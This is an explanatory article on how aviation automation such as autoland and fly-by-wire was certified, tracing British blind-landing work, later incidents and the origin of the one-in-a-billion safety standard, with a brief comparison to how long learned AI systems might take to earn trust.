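# How aviation automation became reliable, and whether AI will take as long

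## What does certifying an aircraft system involve?

Aviation automation is equipment that does some or all of the flying a pilot would otherwise do by hand, or that works out an emergency manoeuvre faster than a crew could. Airliners have carried simple autopilots since the 1930s, and today's jets add automatic landing, computer-run flight controls and collision warnings. Before an airline may carry passengers with any such system, a government regulator must certify it, which means formally finding that it meets the safety rules.

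An autopilot keeps an aircraft on a path the pilots have chosen, such as a heading, an altitude, a rate of descent, or a whole route from the navigation computer. Sensors measure what the aircraft is doing, a computer calculates how far that differs from what the pilots selected, and motors move the control surfaces (the hinged panels on the wings and tail) to correct the difference. The autopilot has separate modes for tasks such as holding altitude or following a radio beam. Pilots can disconnect it at any time with a button and fly by hand.

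Autoland extends the autopilot's control down to the runway. Radio beams from the airport's instrument landing system mark the centreline and the descent path, and a radio altimeter measures height over the last few hundred feet by bouncing a signal off the ground. Just before touchdown, the computer raises the nose (the flare) so that the aircraft touches down gently. On many aircraft, the system also steers along the runway after landing.

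Fly-by-wire replaces the cables and rods that once linked the pilot's controls to the wings and tail. When the pilot moves a stick or column, sensors turn the movement into an electrical signal, and computers calculate how far each control surface should move. The system works all the time, even when the autopilot is off. On many designs the computers also limit the pilot's command, so that pulling the stick fully back does not slow the aircraft into a stall, where the wings lose lift. A crew that lost every computer could lose control of the aircraft, so designers install several. Having several channels for one function is called redundancy, and it means that a single failure does not remove the function.

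The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft without help from the ground. It sends radio queries to their transponders, devices that reply with a code and an altitude, and estimates from the replies how soon two aircraft will meet. A first alert shows the crew where the traffic is. If the gap keeps closing, a second alert gives an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. In most airliners the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

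### Regulators and the two approvals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes international standards but certifies nothing. Under the scheme in ICAO's *Manual of All-Weather Operations* (2024), each member state has to turn those standards into its own law and enforce them, so two countries can hold their airlines to slightly different numerical requirements.

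A certificate covers an aircraft's design, but an airline needs separate approval to use some of the design's capabilities. Under the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018), the agency's guidance on flying in poor visibility, a manufacturer usually demonstrates its equipment once, when the aircraft type gains its certificate. The FAA separately issues each airline documents that permit it to fly down to stated weather limits. To earn this permission, called operational approval, the airline needs trained crews, a maintenance programme and suitably equipped runways. In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012) likewise allows an operator to fly low-visibility approaches only when the competent authority has approved them.

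The FAA compares the limit for a landing to a three-legged stool of aircraft, crew and approach system, and the least capable of the three sets the limit. A crew approved to land with only 300 feet of visibility along the runway must still wait for 600 feet if the aircraft or the approach is approved only for 600.

### Landing categories

Two measurements define those weather limits. Decision height is the height above the runway at which the pilot must break off the approach unless the required lights or markings are in view. Runway visual range is the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights, and instruments beside the runway usually measure it. Regulators use both to group approaches into categories.

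| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range, ICAO | Runway visual range, FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft or higher | 550 m or more (or visibility of 800 m) | 1,800 ft (about 550 m) or more |
| II | Below 200 ft, down to 100 ft | 300 m or more | 1,000 ft (about 300 m) or more |
| III (current) | Below 100 ft, or none | Below 300 m, or no limit | Below 1,000 ft; lowest authorised 300 ft (about 90 m) |
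| IIIA (former) | Below 100 ft, or none | 175 m or more | 700 ft (about 200 m) or more |
| IIIB (former) | Below 50 ft, or none | From 50 m to below 175 m | From 150 ft (about 45 m) to below 700 ft |
| IIIC (former) | None | No limit | No limit |

ICAO and the FAA agree in substance on Categories I and II, apart from rounding between metres and feet. However, the FAA's 1,000-foot figure applies only if the crew uses autoland, or a head-up display that projects guidance onto the pilot's forward view, all the way to touchdown.

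The letters A, B and C are still used in conversation and on some older charts, but the FAA dropped their definitions in 2011 and ICAO removed them from the 2024 edition of its manual. The European agency EASA divides Category III by decision height alone in its certification specification *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022). The former American values appear in an older FAA circular and in *On Instruments*, a 2019 column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The table takes ICAO's former values from a hobby site, Fly Away Simulation, so they deserve more caution. European law had a third set of values in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012*, with 200 metres for IIIA and a minimum of 75 metres for IIIB.

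Category IIIC had no visibility limit, but by 2018 the lowest limit the FAA had authorised for American airlines was 300 feet. Part of the reason is that pilots still have to see well enough to taxi, so ICAO recommends a minimum of 75 metres even for aircraft that can steer themselves along the runway.

The minimum height to which an aircraft may descend also depends on what its autoland system does after a fault. A fail-operational system can finish the landing with its remaining parts, while a fail-passive system leaves the aircraft steady and on its path but does not complete the landing. Crews with fail-operational equipment use an alert height. If a redundant part fails above that height, they abandon the approach. If it fails below, the remaining parts must be able to complete the landing.

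### Failure conditions

Much of certification depends on what a system's faults could do. A failure condition is the effect of one or more faults on the aircraft and the people aboard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the main American safety rule for airliner systems, grades failure conditions by severity and assigns each grade a probability.

| Failure condition | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
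|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; the crew copes easily | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload; possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; the crew may no longer do its job reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

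A further class, with no safety effect, has no limit. The probabilities are averages over every hour that all aircraft of the type will ever fly. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At the limits in the table, one major failure condition would occur about 900 times in the life of that fleet, and one hazardous condition about nine times. One catastrophic condition would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of occurring at all. The bottom row is the one-in-a-billion standard, a rate far too low for test flying to measure directly. The rule itself requires such a condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type.

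A manufacturer cannot get a system certified on calculations alone. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and with almost no exceptions it prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so three computers on one power supply count as one.

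### One autopilot change, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer wants the autopilot on an existing airliner to push the nose down harder when the aircraft arrives above its descent path, so that it reaches the path sooner. This example and its numbers are invented, but it follows the real certification steps.

The first step is a hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what would happen at every stage of flight if the function stopped or did the wrong thing. If the new mode drops out and a warning sounds, the pilots fly the descent by hand, which is a minor condition. An unwanted nose-down push at 35,000 feet could throw unbelted people against the ceiling before the pilots disconnect the autopilot. Engineers would probably grade it hazardous because it might kill someone. The same push 200 feet above the ground would be catastrophic because the pilots would have no time to recover.

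Because the failure is graded catastrophic, no single faulty part may be able to produce the push. The engineers might add a second computer that checks each command and disconnects the autopilot when the two results differ. They might also give each computer its own sensors and power, and limit the nose-down command near the ground. The FAA lists eleven techniques of this kind and warns that one alone is seldom enough.

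Next comes the analysis of how often the protections could fail together. Say the main computer issues a wrong command once in 100,000 hours, and the checking computer fails just as often without any sign. The danger is a wrong command while the checker is already dead. If the checker tests itself every 10 flight hours, it will be dead, on average, for one hour in 20,000. Multiplying the two gives one dangerous event in 2 billion hours, which passes. With a test only every 100 hours, the answer becomes one in 200 million, five times too often, and the FAA's tolerance for such estimates is a factor of about three. (The sum treats every hour of flight as if it were the last moments of an approach, which errs on the side of caution.)

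This works for parts that break, but a software mistake is in every copy from the first day. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that a complex one may have too many possible states for that. For complex systems it looks to design assurance (which it calls "development assurance"), meaning evidence that the developers defined every requirement, checked that the requirements were complete and correct, and verified the finished system against them. It expects more rigour when the possible outcome is worse.

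When safety depends on pilots noticing a fault and reacting, the manufacturer must also verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can act in time, which may require simulator trials. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error, so once a warning seems recognisable and the workload reasonable, analysts may assume that pilots will respond correctly. This assumption is a weakness in an otherwise rigorous method. After an Act of Congress in 2020, the agency revised its guidance to stress clear documentation of pilot response times.

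Engineers then test the new software on the ground, running it in a laboratory rig or simulator and feeding it faults, before test flights begin. Certifying a whole new aircraft takes years. *Improving Aircraft Safety*, a 1980 National Academies review of the FAA's work, describes how a board of senior FAA managers met the manufacturer early to settle which rules applied and how the company would prove compliance, and met it again two or three years later. The board then issued a Type Inspection Authorization, which allowed FAA pilots to begin test flights, and finally the type certificate. A change to one autopilot mode needs only an amendment to the existing certificate and moves faster.

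Company employees designated by the FAA do much of the checking. The National Academies committee found that the industry had more technical competence than the FAA, and credited the satisfactory quality of designs largely to the companies and this designee system. The FAA has reorganised since 1980 but still depends heavily on manufacturers' engineers.

After the certificate is amended, an airline still needs operational approval to use the new mode in fog. To get it, the airline revises its manuals and training and shows that the system performs with its own crews and aircraft. The airline must then report to the FAA how many low-visibility approaches it flies, how many are unsatisfactory and which components its mechanics have to remove unexpectedly. If the new mode starts to miss the descent path at one airport, the pattern should appear in those reports, and the airline must correct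 the problem or stop using the mode there.

Every step so far assumes that someone wrote down what the autopilot should do. A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from training on data instead, so its developers have no written rules to check it against line by line. People who forecast the pace of AI cite aviation because it is a well-documented case of handing life-and-death work to machines, and because the handover took decades of staged approvals and fixes after accidents. Some infer that learned systems will need about as long before they are trusted with consequential work, but others dispute this.

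## How did automatic landing go from experiment to routine use in fog?

Engineers developed automatic landing so that aircraft could land in fog. During the Second World War, bomber crews returning to Britain in the early morning sometimes found every landing site fogged in, and some died trying to land. After the war, winter fog thickened by coal smoke could close London's Heathrow airport to airlines for days. In 1945 and 1946 the British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU), with staff from its aircraft and radar research establishments, to work on landing for the air force, the navy and the airlines. The unit demonstrated an automatic landing in 1950, but British airliners did not gain approval to land that way in thick fog until 1972.

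### Why the unit chose full automation

In 1945 a research crew at RAF Defford made a crude automatic landing in a Boeing 247 in complete darkness, letting the autopilot follow an American radio beam system, SCS 51, all the way to the ground. The aircraft was slow enough, and its path shallow enough, to fly straight onto the runway without flaring. SCS 51 became the basis of the instrument landing system that ICAO adopted in 1948.

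Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained why BLEU wanted to go further. (The surviving copy also bears the date April 1948.) With SCS 51, a skilful pilot could reach a point 200 to 250 feet up and about 1,200 yards from touchdown, but from there he had to see the ground. A screen could show him a picture of the runway, but only with radio waves short enough to show detail and long enough to pass through any weather, and Taylor doubted that such waves existed. The alternative was to automate the pilot's task. A pilot flying blind combines gyroscope readings and radio signals and moves the controls accordingly, and Taylor thought it logical to link those inputs to the controls electrically. He admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether a "black box" working to fixed laws could replace the pilot.

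American engineers were less convinced. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) describes a system the FAA was still developing in 1961, in which small radio beacons along the runway would produce the runway's outline on a cockpit screen while the pilot flew by hand. BLEU had examined and rejected the same idea because it added to the pilot's workload and the screen could show only limited information. That year the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to BLEU's airfield near Bedford and tried the British equipment for three months. The trial persuaded the FAA to back automatic landing, though it kept working on its own alternative for some time.

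### How the landing worked

The instrument landing system has two transmitters. The localizer stands beyond the far end of the runway and sends out two overlapping beams, one carrying a 90-hertz tone and the other a 150-hertz tone, aimed slightly to either side of the centreline. An aircraft on the centreline receives both tones at equal strength. If it strays, the difference in strength shows which way and roughly how far. The glide slope transmitter does the same for height, with one beam a little above the correct path and one a little below.

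Beam guidance in the 1940s was not good enough near the ground, where buildings reflected the signals and bent the path. Aircraft also had less room to correct their course as they descended. On a standard approach, an aircraft is 6,000 feet from its touchdown point at a height of 300 feet, but only 2,000 feet away at 100 feet. A small course change at 180 knots takes about 10 seconds and 3,000 feet, so an autopilot can complete one before touchdown if it starts at a height of 300 feet, but not if it starts at 100 feet.

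BLEU replaced the beams for the last part of the landing. It laid a "leader cable" about a mile long on each side of the runway for sideways guidance, and a detector in the aircraft used the cables' magnetic fields to find the line midway between them. For height, it built a radio altimeter that transmitted a signal of constantly changing frequency. By the time the echo came back from the ground, the transmitter's frequency had changed, and the difference between the two frequencies gave the height to within about 2 feet.

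*Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* (McManus, 1970) summarised the sequence that came out of this work. McManus was an engineer at Hawker Siddeley, which built the Trident airliner.

1. The autopilot follows the glide slope and localizer down to between 100 and 150 feet, while an automatic throttle controls the speed.
2. From there to about 50 feet it disregards the glide slope and holds the nose at a constant angle, so the aircraft keeps descending at much the same rate.
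3. At about 50 feet the flare begins. The radio altimeter now controls the descent, and the throttles close at a steady rate.
4. In a crosswind the aircraft has been pointing partly into the wind to stay on the centreline. Just before touchdown the autopilot uses the rudder to swing the nose into line with the runway, which pilots call kicking off drift.

The automatic flare keeps the aircraft's rate of descent, in feet per second, at one-fifth of its height in feet. At 50 feet the aircraft descends at 10 feet per second, and at 10 feet it descends at 2. The equation is H + k(dH/dt) = 0, where H is the height and k is a time constant, here 5 seconds. The solution is an exponential curve that approaches the ground but never reaches it, so the target has to be below the runway. With k at 5 seconds, touching down at 2 feet per second requires a target 10 feet below the runway. In Taylor's trials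 the best value of k was about 4.5 seconds. Pilots landing by eye followed a similar curve but flared much later, with a k of only about 1.5 seconds.

The leader cable did not last, because many airports had no room for it. By 1958 the unit had made automatic landings on a good site with the localizer alone, and in the early 1960s the manufacturer Standard Telephones & Cables redesigned the localizer's aerials, which made the cable unnecessary and automatic landing much cheaper to install. But aircraft then relied all the way to the runway on a radio beam that vehicles and other aircraft could disturb.

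### From the first demonstration to the bombers

BLEU put the whole system into a de Havilland Devon, a small transport aircraft for about ten people, and gave its first demonstration on 3 July 1950. Progress then slowed because the Royal Air Force (RAF) had more urgent work for the unit, such as landing fighters in quick succession. In 1954 the RAF issued a formal requirement for automatic landing on its V-bombers, which carried Britain's nuclear weapons and had to operate in any weather. That November a Vickers Varsity, a much larger aircraft than the Devon, made its first fully automatic approach and landing.

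Work on jets began in the Canberra bomber and nearly stopped in 1956. In April the unit lost the use of the airfield at Woodbridge, which had the only suitable leader cable. In September a Canberra returning from tests crashed after an engine failure, killing the pilot, Les Coe, and the scientist in charge of the project, Joe Birkle. BLEU moved to Bedford the next year and started again with another Canberra. One of its scientists logged the adjustments. In March 1958 a tailwind of 20 to 25 knots made the aircraft float along the runway before touching down. By late June, after more than 20 further flights, he called the results very pleasing, and in August he recorded a landing with "hands and feet off".

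The unit had made more than 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958. Its superintendent wrote in *Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959) that the system performed much better than pilots did by hand in good visibility. The Vulcan bomber made its first automatic landings between December 1959 and April 1960, and the RAF accepted the system for service in 1961. In December 1962 the Minister of Aviation, Julian Amery, told Parliament that there had been over 10,000 safe automatic landings (Hansard, 1962). He added that the system was coming into use on the V-bombers and Argosy transports, and that he was discussing a civil version for two new airliners, the Trident and the VC10.

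### Why airliners needed more channels

The bomber system had a single channel, so one broken part could end automatic control at any moment. Charnley called safety and reliability the outstanding problem for civil use. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that a channel fails once in 1,000 hours and that a failure is dangerous only in the last 30 seconds of a landing in fog. The chance of a dangerous failure is then about 8 in a million per landing. The RAF could accept such a risk for bombers that had to get home in any weather, but it is more than 80 times the limit that British regulators were about to set for airliners.

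With three channels, any two of which can complete the landing, the danger is that two fail in the same 30 seconds. On the same numbers, that happens about once in 5 billion landings. The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently.

In 1959 the two state airlines ordered different designs. British European Airways (BEA), whose network suffered more from fog than any other airline's, chose a triplex system from Smiths for the Trident. Its three channels ran in parallel with no shared parts, and each produced its own physical output. Torque-sensing switches compared the outputs and disconnected any channel that disagreed with the other two. The remaining two could finish the landing, but if they then disagreed, the comparison could not show which was faulty.

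British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) chose a duplicated monitored system from Elliott for the VC10. It had two autopilots, each with its own monitor. If an autopilot and its monitor did not match, that autopilot disconnected and the other, still monitored, carried on. Both designs were fail-operational, meaning they could lose a channel and still land. Concorde later used an improved version of the VC10 system.

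At first, the Trident's triplex system sometimes disconnected channels that had no real fault. Engineers eventually cured this by building controlled slack into the torque switches, so that small differences between channels no longer triggered a disconnect. The amount of slack is a compromise, since too much delays the detection of a real fault. Majendie (1963), in *Automatic Landing*, reported that the equipment for the Trident and for the RAF's Belfast transport was leaving the prototype stage, at what he called a civil standard of safety.

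### One accident in ten million landings

In 1961 the Air Registration Board, which then certified British airliners, issued a working document, Paper 367, *Airworthiness Requirements for Autoflare and Automatic Landing*. It set a target of at most one accident caused by the system in every ten million landings. The usual explanation is that airlines then had about one fatal landing accident per million landings, and the Board wanted the automatic system to be ten times safer so that it would add almost nothing to passengers' existing risk. The Board counted landings instead of flight hours because the danger is confined to the last moments of the flight.

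Paper 367 also formed the basis of the visibility categories that ICAO adopted in 1965, but the requirements took a long time to become ordinary regulations. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, wrote that they still existed only as technical notes and working drafts, because the Board did not want to devise arbitrary rules for such a new operation. Europe's joint requirements for all-weather operations date from 1985, according to the references in Sir John Charnley's *Presidential Address* (1989) to the Royal Institute of Navigation. By 1985, airliners had been landing automatically for 20 years.

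An automatic landing can go wrong because equipment fails, or because the aircraft lands too far to one side, too long or too hard even though everything is working. Engineers addressed equipment failure with redundancy and the kind of calculation above. For the second problem, nobody could make ten million test landings, so engineers measured the scatter of a limited number, fitted a statistical curve to it, and used the curve to estimate how often such landings would occur.

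Taylor's early figures illustrate the method. He recorded 100 approaches at Woodbridge and assumed that the sideways errors followed a bell curve. On that assumption, half of the approaches should fall within 16 yards of the centreline. He attributed 11 yards of error to the radio beam and 12 to the autopilot's control of the aircraft. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 16 yards.

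Taylor did not extrapolate further, but if the errors follow a Gaussian curve, a figure of 16 yards for half the results means a standard deviation of about 24 yards. One result in ten million would then lie more than 5.3 standard deviations, or about 126 yards, from the middle. A runway would have to be some 250 yards wide to meet the later target, and on one 50 yards wide about 29 per cent of those approaches would have missed the paving. Meeting the target on a 50-yard runway takes a standard deviation below 5 yards, which helps explain why BLEU wanted the leader cable.

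The weak point is the assumption about the shape of the curve. Even ten thousand approaches provide almost no direct evidence about an event that happens once in ten million. A system with a standard deviation of 4.7 yards just meets the target on paper. But if something disturbed the beam on one landing in 10,000 and tripled the scatter, the aircraft would miss the runway about 75 times as often as the target allows, and a test programme of several thousand landings would probably include no disturbed landing. The analysts therefore also had to ask what could disturb the beam, and someone had to prevent those disturbances.

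### How the Trident reached its lowest limits

Certifying the whole system down to touchdown in fog would have taken longer than the airlines were willing to wait. According to Ferrier, the developers proposed approving it in stages, and ICAO's categories set a specific weather limit for each stage.

The first stage was called autoflare, and crews used it in good visibility. The pilot brought the aircraft down until he could see the runway clearly. The crew then switched off the part of the autopilot that controlled roll, and the second officer steered by hand while the autopilot raised the nose for touchdown. He was ready to disconnect it at the first deviation. The Air Registration Board approved this for the Trident on 3 June 1965. Its annual report, as quoted in *Ear‐to‐ground* (1966), claimed that the Trident was the first aircraft in the world to use automatic control to touchdown with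 fare-paying passengers. The flight generally credited with the first landing was BEA's service from Paris to Heathrow on 10 June. (Ferrier gives 6 October, which is probably 10/6 read in the American order.)

Once the autopilot had proved reliable in the flare, BEA added automatic control of the throttles. As engineers improved the localizer on the ground, crews left the roll control engaged for longer, until the aircraft was landing entirely automatically. A fault in good weather did little harm because the pilots could see the runway and take over, and each landing added to experience with the equipment that would later be used in fog. In his *Aircraft Engineering* article "The necessity for all weather operations", BLEU's superintendent O. B. St. John acknowledged that the industry had not yet reached the target of one in ten million. He wanted airlines to build up experience by making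 automatic landings on scheduled services in good visibility.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU demonstrates the system in a Devon | July 1950 | About 5 years after the unit began |
| RAF accepts it for the Vulcan | 1961 | About 11 years |
| Trident autoflare approved with passengers | June 1965 | About 4 years |
| Trident approved for Category II | February 1968 | 2 years 8 months |
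| Trident approved for Category IIIA | May 1972 | 4 years 3 months |
| Trident approved for Category IIIB | 1975 | About 3 years |

The French Caravelle gained Category III approval on 28 December 1968, more than three years before the Trident.

By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. That was enough to reveal some common faults, but it was only about one two-hundredth of ten million, too few to confirm that the system met the target. Ferrier writes that early Tridents sometimes landed hard, and he links this to the fatigue cracks that inspectors found in some wing spars in the 1970s. The airline scrapped the affected aircraft because repairs would have cost too much.

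Safety evidence only partly determined how quickly automatic landing became routine. The FAA had certified an automatic landing system for the Boeing 707 by 1965, according to *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft* (1965). Aviation Week (1965) reported that Boeing and Bendix had spent two years on it and designed it with Category IIIA in mind. But American airlines had little use for landing at the lowest visibility limits. Their worst visibility often came with gusty winds that early autoland could not handle, or with snow that stopped flying anyway, and few American airports had suitable runways. BOAC's VC10s had made only 3,500 automatic landings when the airline cut back their use in 1974 to save money.

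British Airways, formed from BEA and BOAC, bought the new Boeing 757 to replace its Tridents, but the 757 was at first less capable in fog than they were. The airline had twelve runways on its domestic routes where full Category III equipment was useful. North America then had only two or three, so a senior Boeing executive could not understand the airline's concern.

Cost also led engineers to question whether the redundancy was needed. Brown and Gurney (1979), in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, noted that landing with less than 400 metres of visibility had generally been thought to require a fail-operational system. By then there was worldwide interest in whether a simpler fail-passive autopilot, with the pilot taking over after a fault, could be as safe. Another option was the head-up display. In 1989 Alaska Airlines became the first airline to land a passenger jet by hand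 in Category III weather using one. European regulators were reluctant to approve combining a simpler autopilot with a head-up display until joint work by British Airways, Alaska Airlines and Boeing showed that it was feasible.

### What went wrong in service

On 21 November 1989 a British Airways Boeing 747, known as November Oscar, approached Heathrow in fog after a flight from Bahrain. The autopilots did not hold the localizer beam properly, and the aircraft drifted to the right of the centreline. Captain Glen Stewart continued below the height at which he should have abandoned the approach. The 747 came within about 75 feet of the ground and passed low over a hotel beside the airport before climbing away. The crew landed safely on the second attempt. In 1991 a jury convicted Stewart of negligently endangering the aircraft and its passengers, and the court fined him £2,000.

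The autopilot's poor tracking should only have led to a second approach, but it became dangerous because the crew took too long to abandon the first. In the FAA's image of the three-legged stool, the crew was the weak leg. Illness had affected the crew during the trip, and the first officer was not approved for landings in such fog, a requirement that the airline had waived by radio.

In the Munich incident of 3 November 2011, an automatic landing went wrong because of conditions on the ground. A Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was arriving from Manchester with 147 passengers and 15 crew. The captain chose to land automatically, although the weather did not require it, with visibility of 2,000 metres and a cloud base of 300 feet. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that a smaller jet taking off ahead of the 777 disturbed the localizer signal. About 50 feet above the runway,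 the 777 began to bank left.

It touched down on its left wheels 420 metres past the start of the runway, and the autopilot, still engaged, switched to steering along the localizer. About 500 metres further on, the aircraft left the runway at 123 knots. The captain pressed the buttons for an automatic go-around, but nothing happened, because that mode switches off once the wheels are on the ground. Neither pilot had noticed. When both pushed hard on the right rudder pedals, the autopilot disconnected, and the 777 swung back across the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt.

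Redundancy gave no protection here. According to the case summary *Singapore Airlines*, all three of the 777's localizer antennas recorded the same irregular signal as the aircraft descended from about 110 to 30 feet. This was a common-cause failure, so comparing the three receivers could not reveal the error. The 777 also had a monitor that could detect interference and hold the aircraft steady for a short time on its inertial sensors, but the aircraft still followed the disturbed beam.

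The procedures used in poor visibility would have protected the beam. Controllers keep aircraft and vehicles out of the area where they could disturb it, and they leave more space between arrivals. The aircraft was certified to land with 100 metres of visibility, but these procedures were not in force at Munich because the weather was much better than that. AVweb's *Autoland Runway Excursion Blamed On Pilots* reports that the crew had not told air traffic control about the automatic landing. The BFU also blamed the airline's manual, which recommended automatic landings in Category I conditions and did not require crews to consider the state of the ground environment.

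### Autoland today, and the emergency version

Crews still land by hand in most weather. They use autoland in fog, and occasionally in clear conditions to keep the aircraft and themselves qualified. The 777 at Munich had made an automatic landing in Singapore eight days earlier. Large airliners normally need two or three working autopilots to land automatically, and in a typical system the computers test themselves and their sensors before the crew can select the lowest limits. Autoland also has wind limits, which on the Boeing 747-400 are 25 knots for a headwind or crosswind and 10 for a tailwind.

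Protecting the beam requires more space between aircraft, which reduces an airport's capacity. During a long spell of fog at Heathrow in December 2006, the extra spacing cut landings from about 60 an hour to 30, causing severe delays even though most of the aircraft could land themselves.

Autoland has also spread to light aircraft, as an emergency system for when the pilot can no longer fly. Garmin, an American avionics manufacturer, began studying such a system in 2001 and started full development in 2010. A passenger presses a guarded red button, or the system activates itself. The system then chooses an airport after checking the weather, winds and fuel, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands, and stops the engine. Flight testing began in 2014 and included 329 landings in a Cessna 400, another 300 in other aircraft and more than 170 in a Piper M600. The FAA certified the system on its first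 aircraft in 2020. King Air Magazine reports that over 1,700 aircraft across eight models now have it.

About 800 test landings would be very little evidence for an airliner's autoland, because it has to be at least as safe as two healthy pilots. Emergency autoland replaces a pilot who is unconscious or dead, so even a system that failed once in a thousand landings would save nearly everyone who needed it. The greater risk for the fleet is that the system might take control when nobody needs it to.

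Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Flying's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* reports that the system activated automatically after the pressure failed at 23,000 feet, with two conscious pilots and no passengers aboard. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, as heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* also describes. They watched it fly the approach and land safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and could have taken over at any time. Early reports wrongly suggested that the pilot was incapacitated, because the system had transmitted that message by radio, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) carried an FAA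 statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

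## Where did the one-in-a-billion standard come from, and can it be tested?

In 1961 the Air Registration Board set a limit for autoland of one accident in ten million landings. That limit covered one system in the last moments of a flight. Ten years later, British requirements applied the same kind of limit to every system on an airliner, for every hour it flies, and this led to the one-in-a-billion standard. The standard rests on a short calculation with round numbers, and no manufacturer can show by testing that a new aircraft meets it.

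### From autoland to Concorde

Early airworthiness rules mostly told designers what to build. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain from jamming. Such rules worked while systems were simple and separate, because a fault in one seldom affected another. The main exception was the electrical supply, which several systems shared. Autoland had far more connections to other systems, and nobody had enough experience with it to prescribe how it should be built.

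The Board therefore began from the level of safety it wanted. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) cites a paper that Howard and G. S. Bishop wrote for the Board in March 1960 on how reliable automatic landing equipment had to be. *The Safety and Reliability of Complex Systems* (Lloyd, 1966) contrasted rules drawn from past experience with rules derived by choosing a level of safety and working out how often each fault may occur. Lloyd worked for the Board, which by then was also applying the probability method to supersonic aircraft.

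Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, had complex new systems and no service record. According to the references in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994), the Board proposed a method for assessing aircraft systems in January 1969, and Concorde's own standard followed in July. The Board revised its requirements for ordinary British aircraft in November 1971, and the joint European requirements had reached their third change by December 1976.

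### The derivation

The FAA sets out the British reasoning in an appendix to its 2024 guidance:

1. In the 1960s a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 per cent of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. A new aircraft's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours.
3. An airliner has no more than about 100 failure conditions that would be catastrophic.
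4. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each one a limit of one in a billion hours.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Concorde's standard originally stopped at the second step, limiting all catastrophic conditions together to one in 10 million hours. It set no figure for an individual catastrophic condition because no single failure was supposed to be able to cause one, however unlikely the failure. During Concorde's certification, the British authority found it close to impractical to add up every hazard on the aircraft, so it assumed there were 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each its own share of the limit.

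Vincent reaches the same answer from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. That puts the share due to systems at four in 10 million, which he lowers to one in 10 million because the aim was to improve safety. The accident rates in the two accounts differ by a factor of four, but both accounts end at one in a billion because of rounding to a power of ten. The figure of 100 conditions is also a convenience. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended risk.

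Vincent notes that a person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours. At one accident per million hours, someone who spent all 100 years in the air would average a little less than one accident. At one per billion hours, there would be about one accident in 1,100 such lifetimes.

### Rule 25.1309 and the 2024 revision

The American version is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, in the part that covers large airliners. Its basic safety criteria date from 1970 and used words such as "extremely improbable". The FAA added numbers in 1982, in a circular that explained how to comply. The agency mainly wanted to keep the accident rate from rising as aircraft acquired more systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

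The 1982 circular had three grades of failure, while the British had four. When the FAA and the European authorities aligned their guidance later in the 1980s, the Europeans kept the "hazardous" grade and the Americans only implied something similar. The one-in-10-million limit for hazardous conditions became explicit in American requirements only in 2024, when the FAA added that grade to the rule itself.

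The more important change in 2024 concerned hidden faults. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the circular then in force, designers were expected to assume that further failures, including undetected ones, would follow the first, unless the combination was extremely improbable. That left a gap, because a hidden fault can leave an aircraft one failure away from an accident for months, even though the combined probability looks tiny. *When Failure is an Option* (2009), a study of redundancy by the sociologist John Downer, gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder. A valve in its control system had a main slide and a reserve slide. In 1995 the FAA criticised the design because the reserve slide could fail without anyone knowing.

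The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised 25.1309, acknowledged that the old regulations did not prevent the agency from certifying such an aircraft. The new rule adds two limits for cases where one hidden fault plus one more failure would be catastrophic. The probability that the hidden fault is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the failures that could then cause a catastrophe must together occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours.

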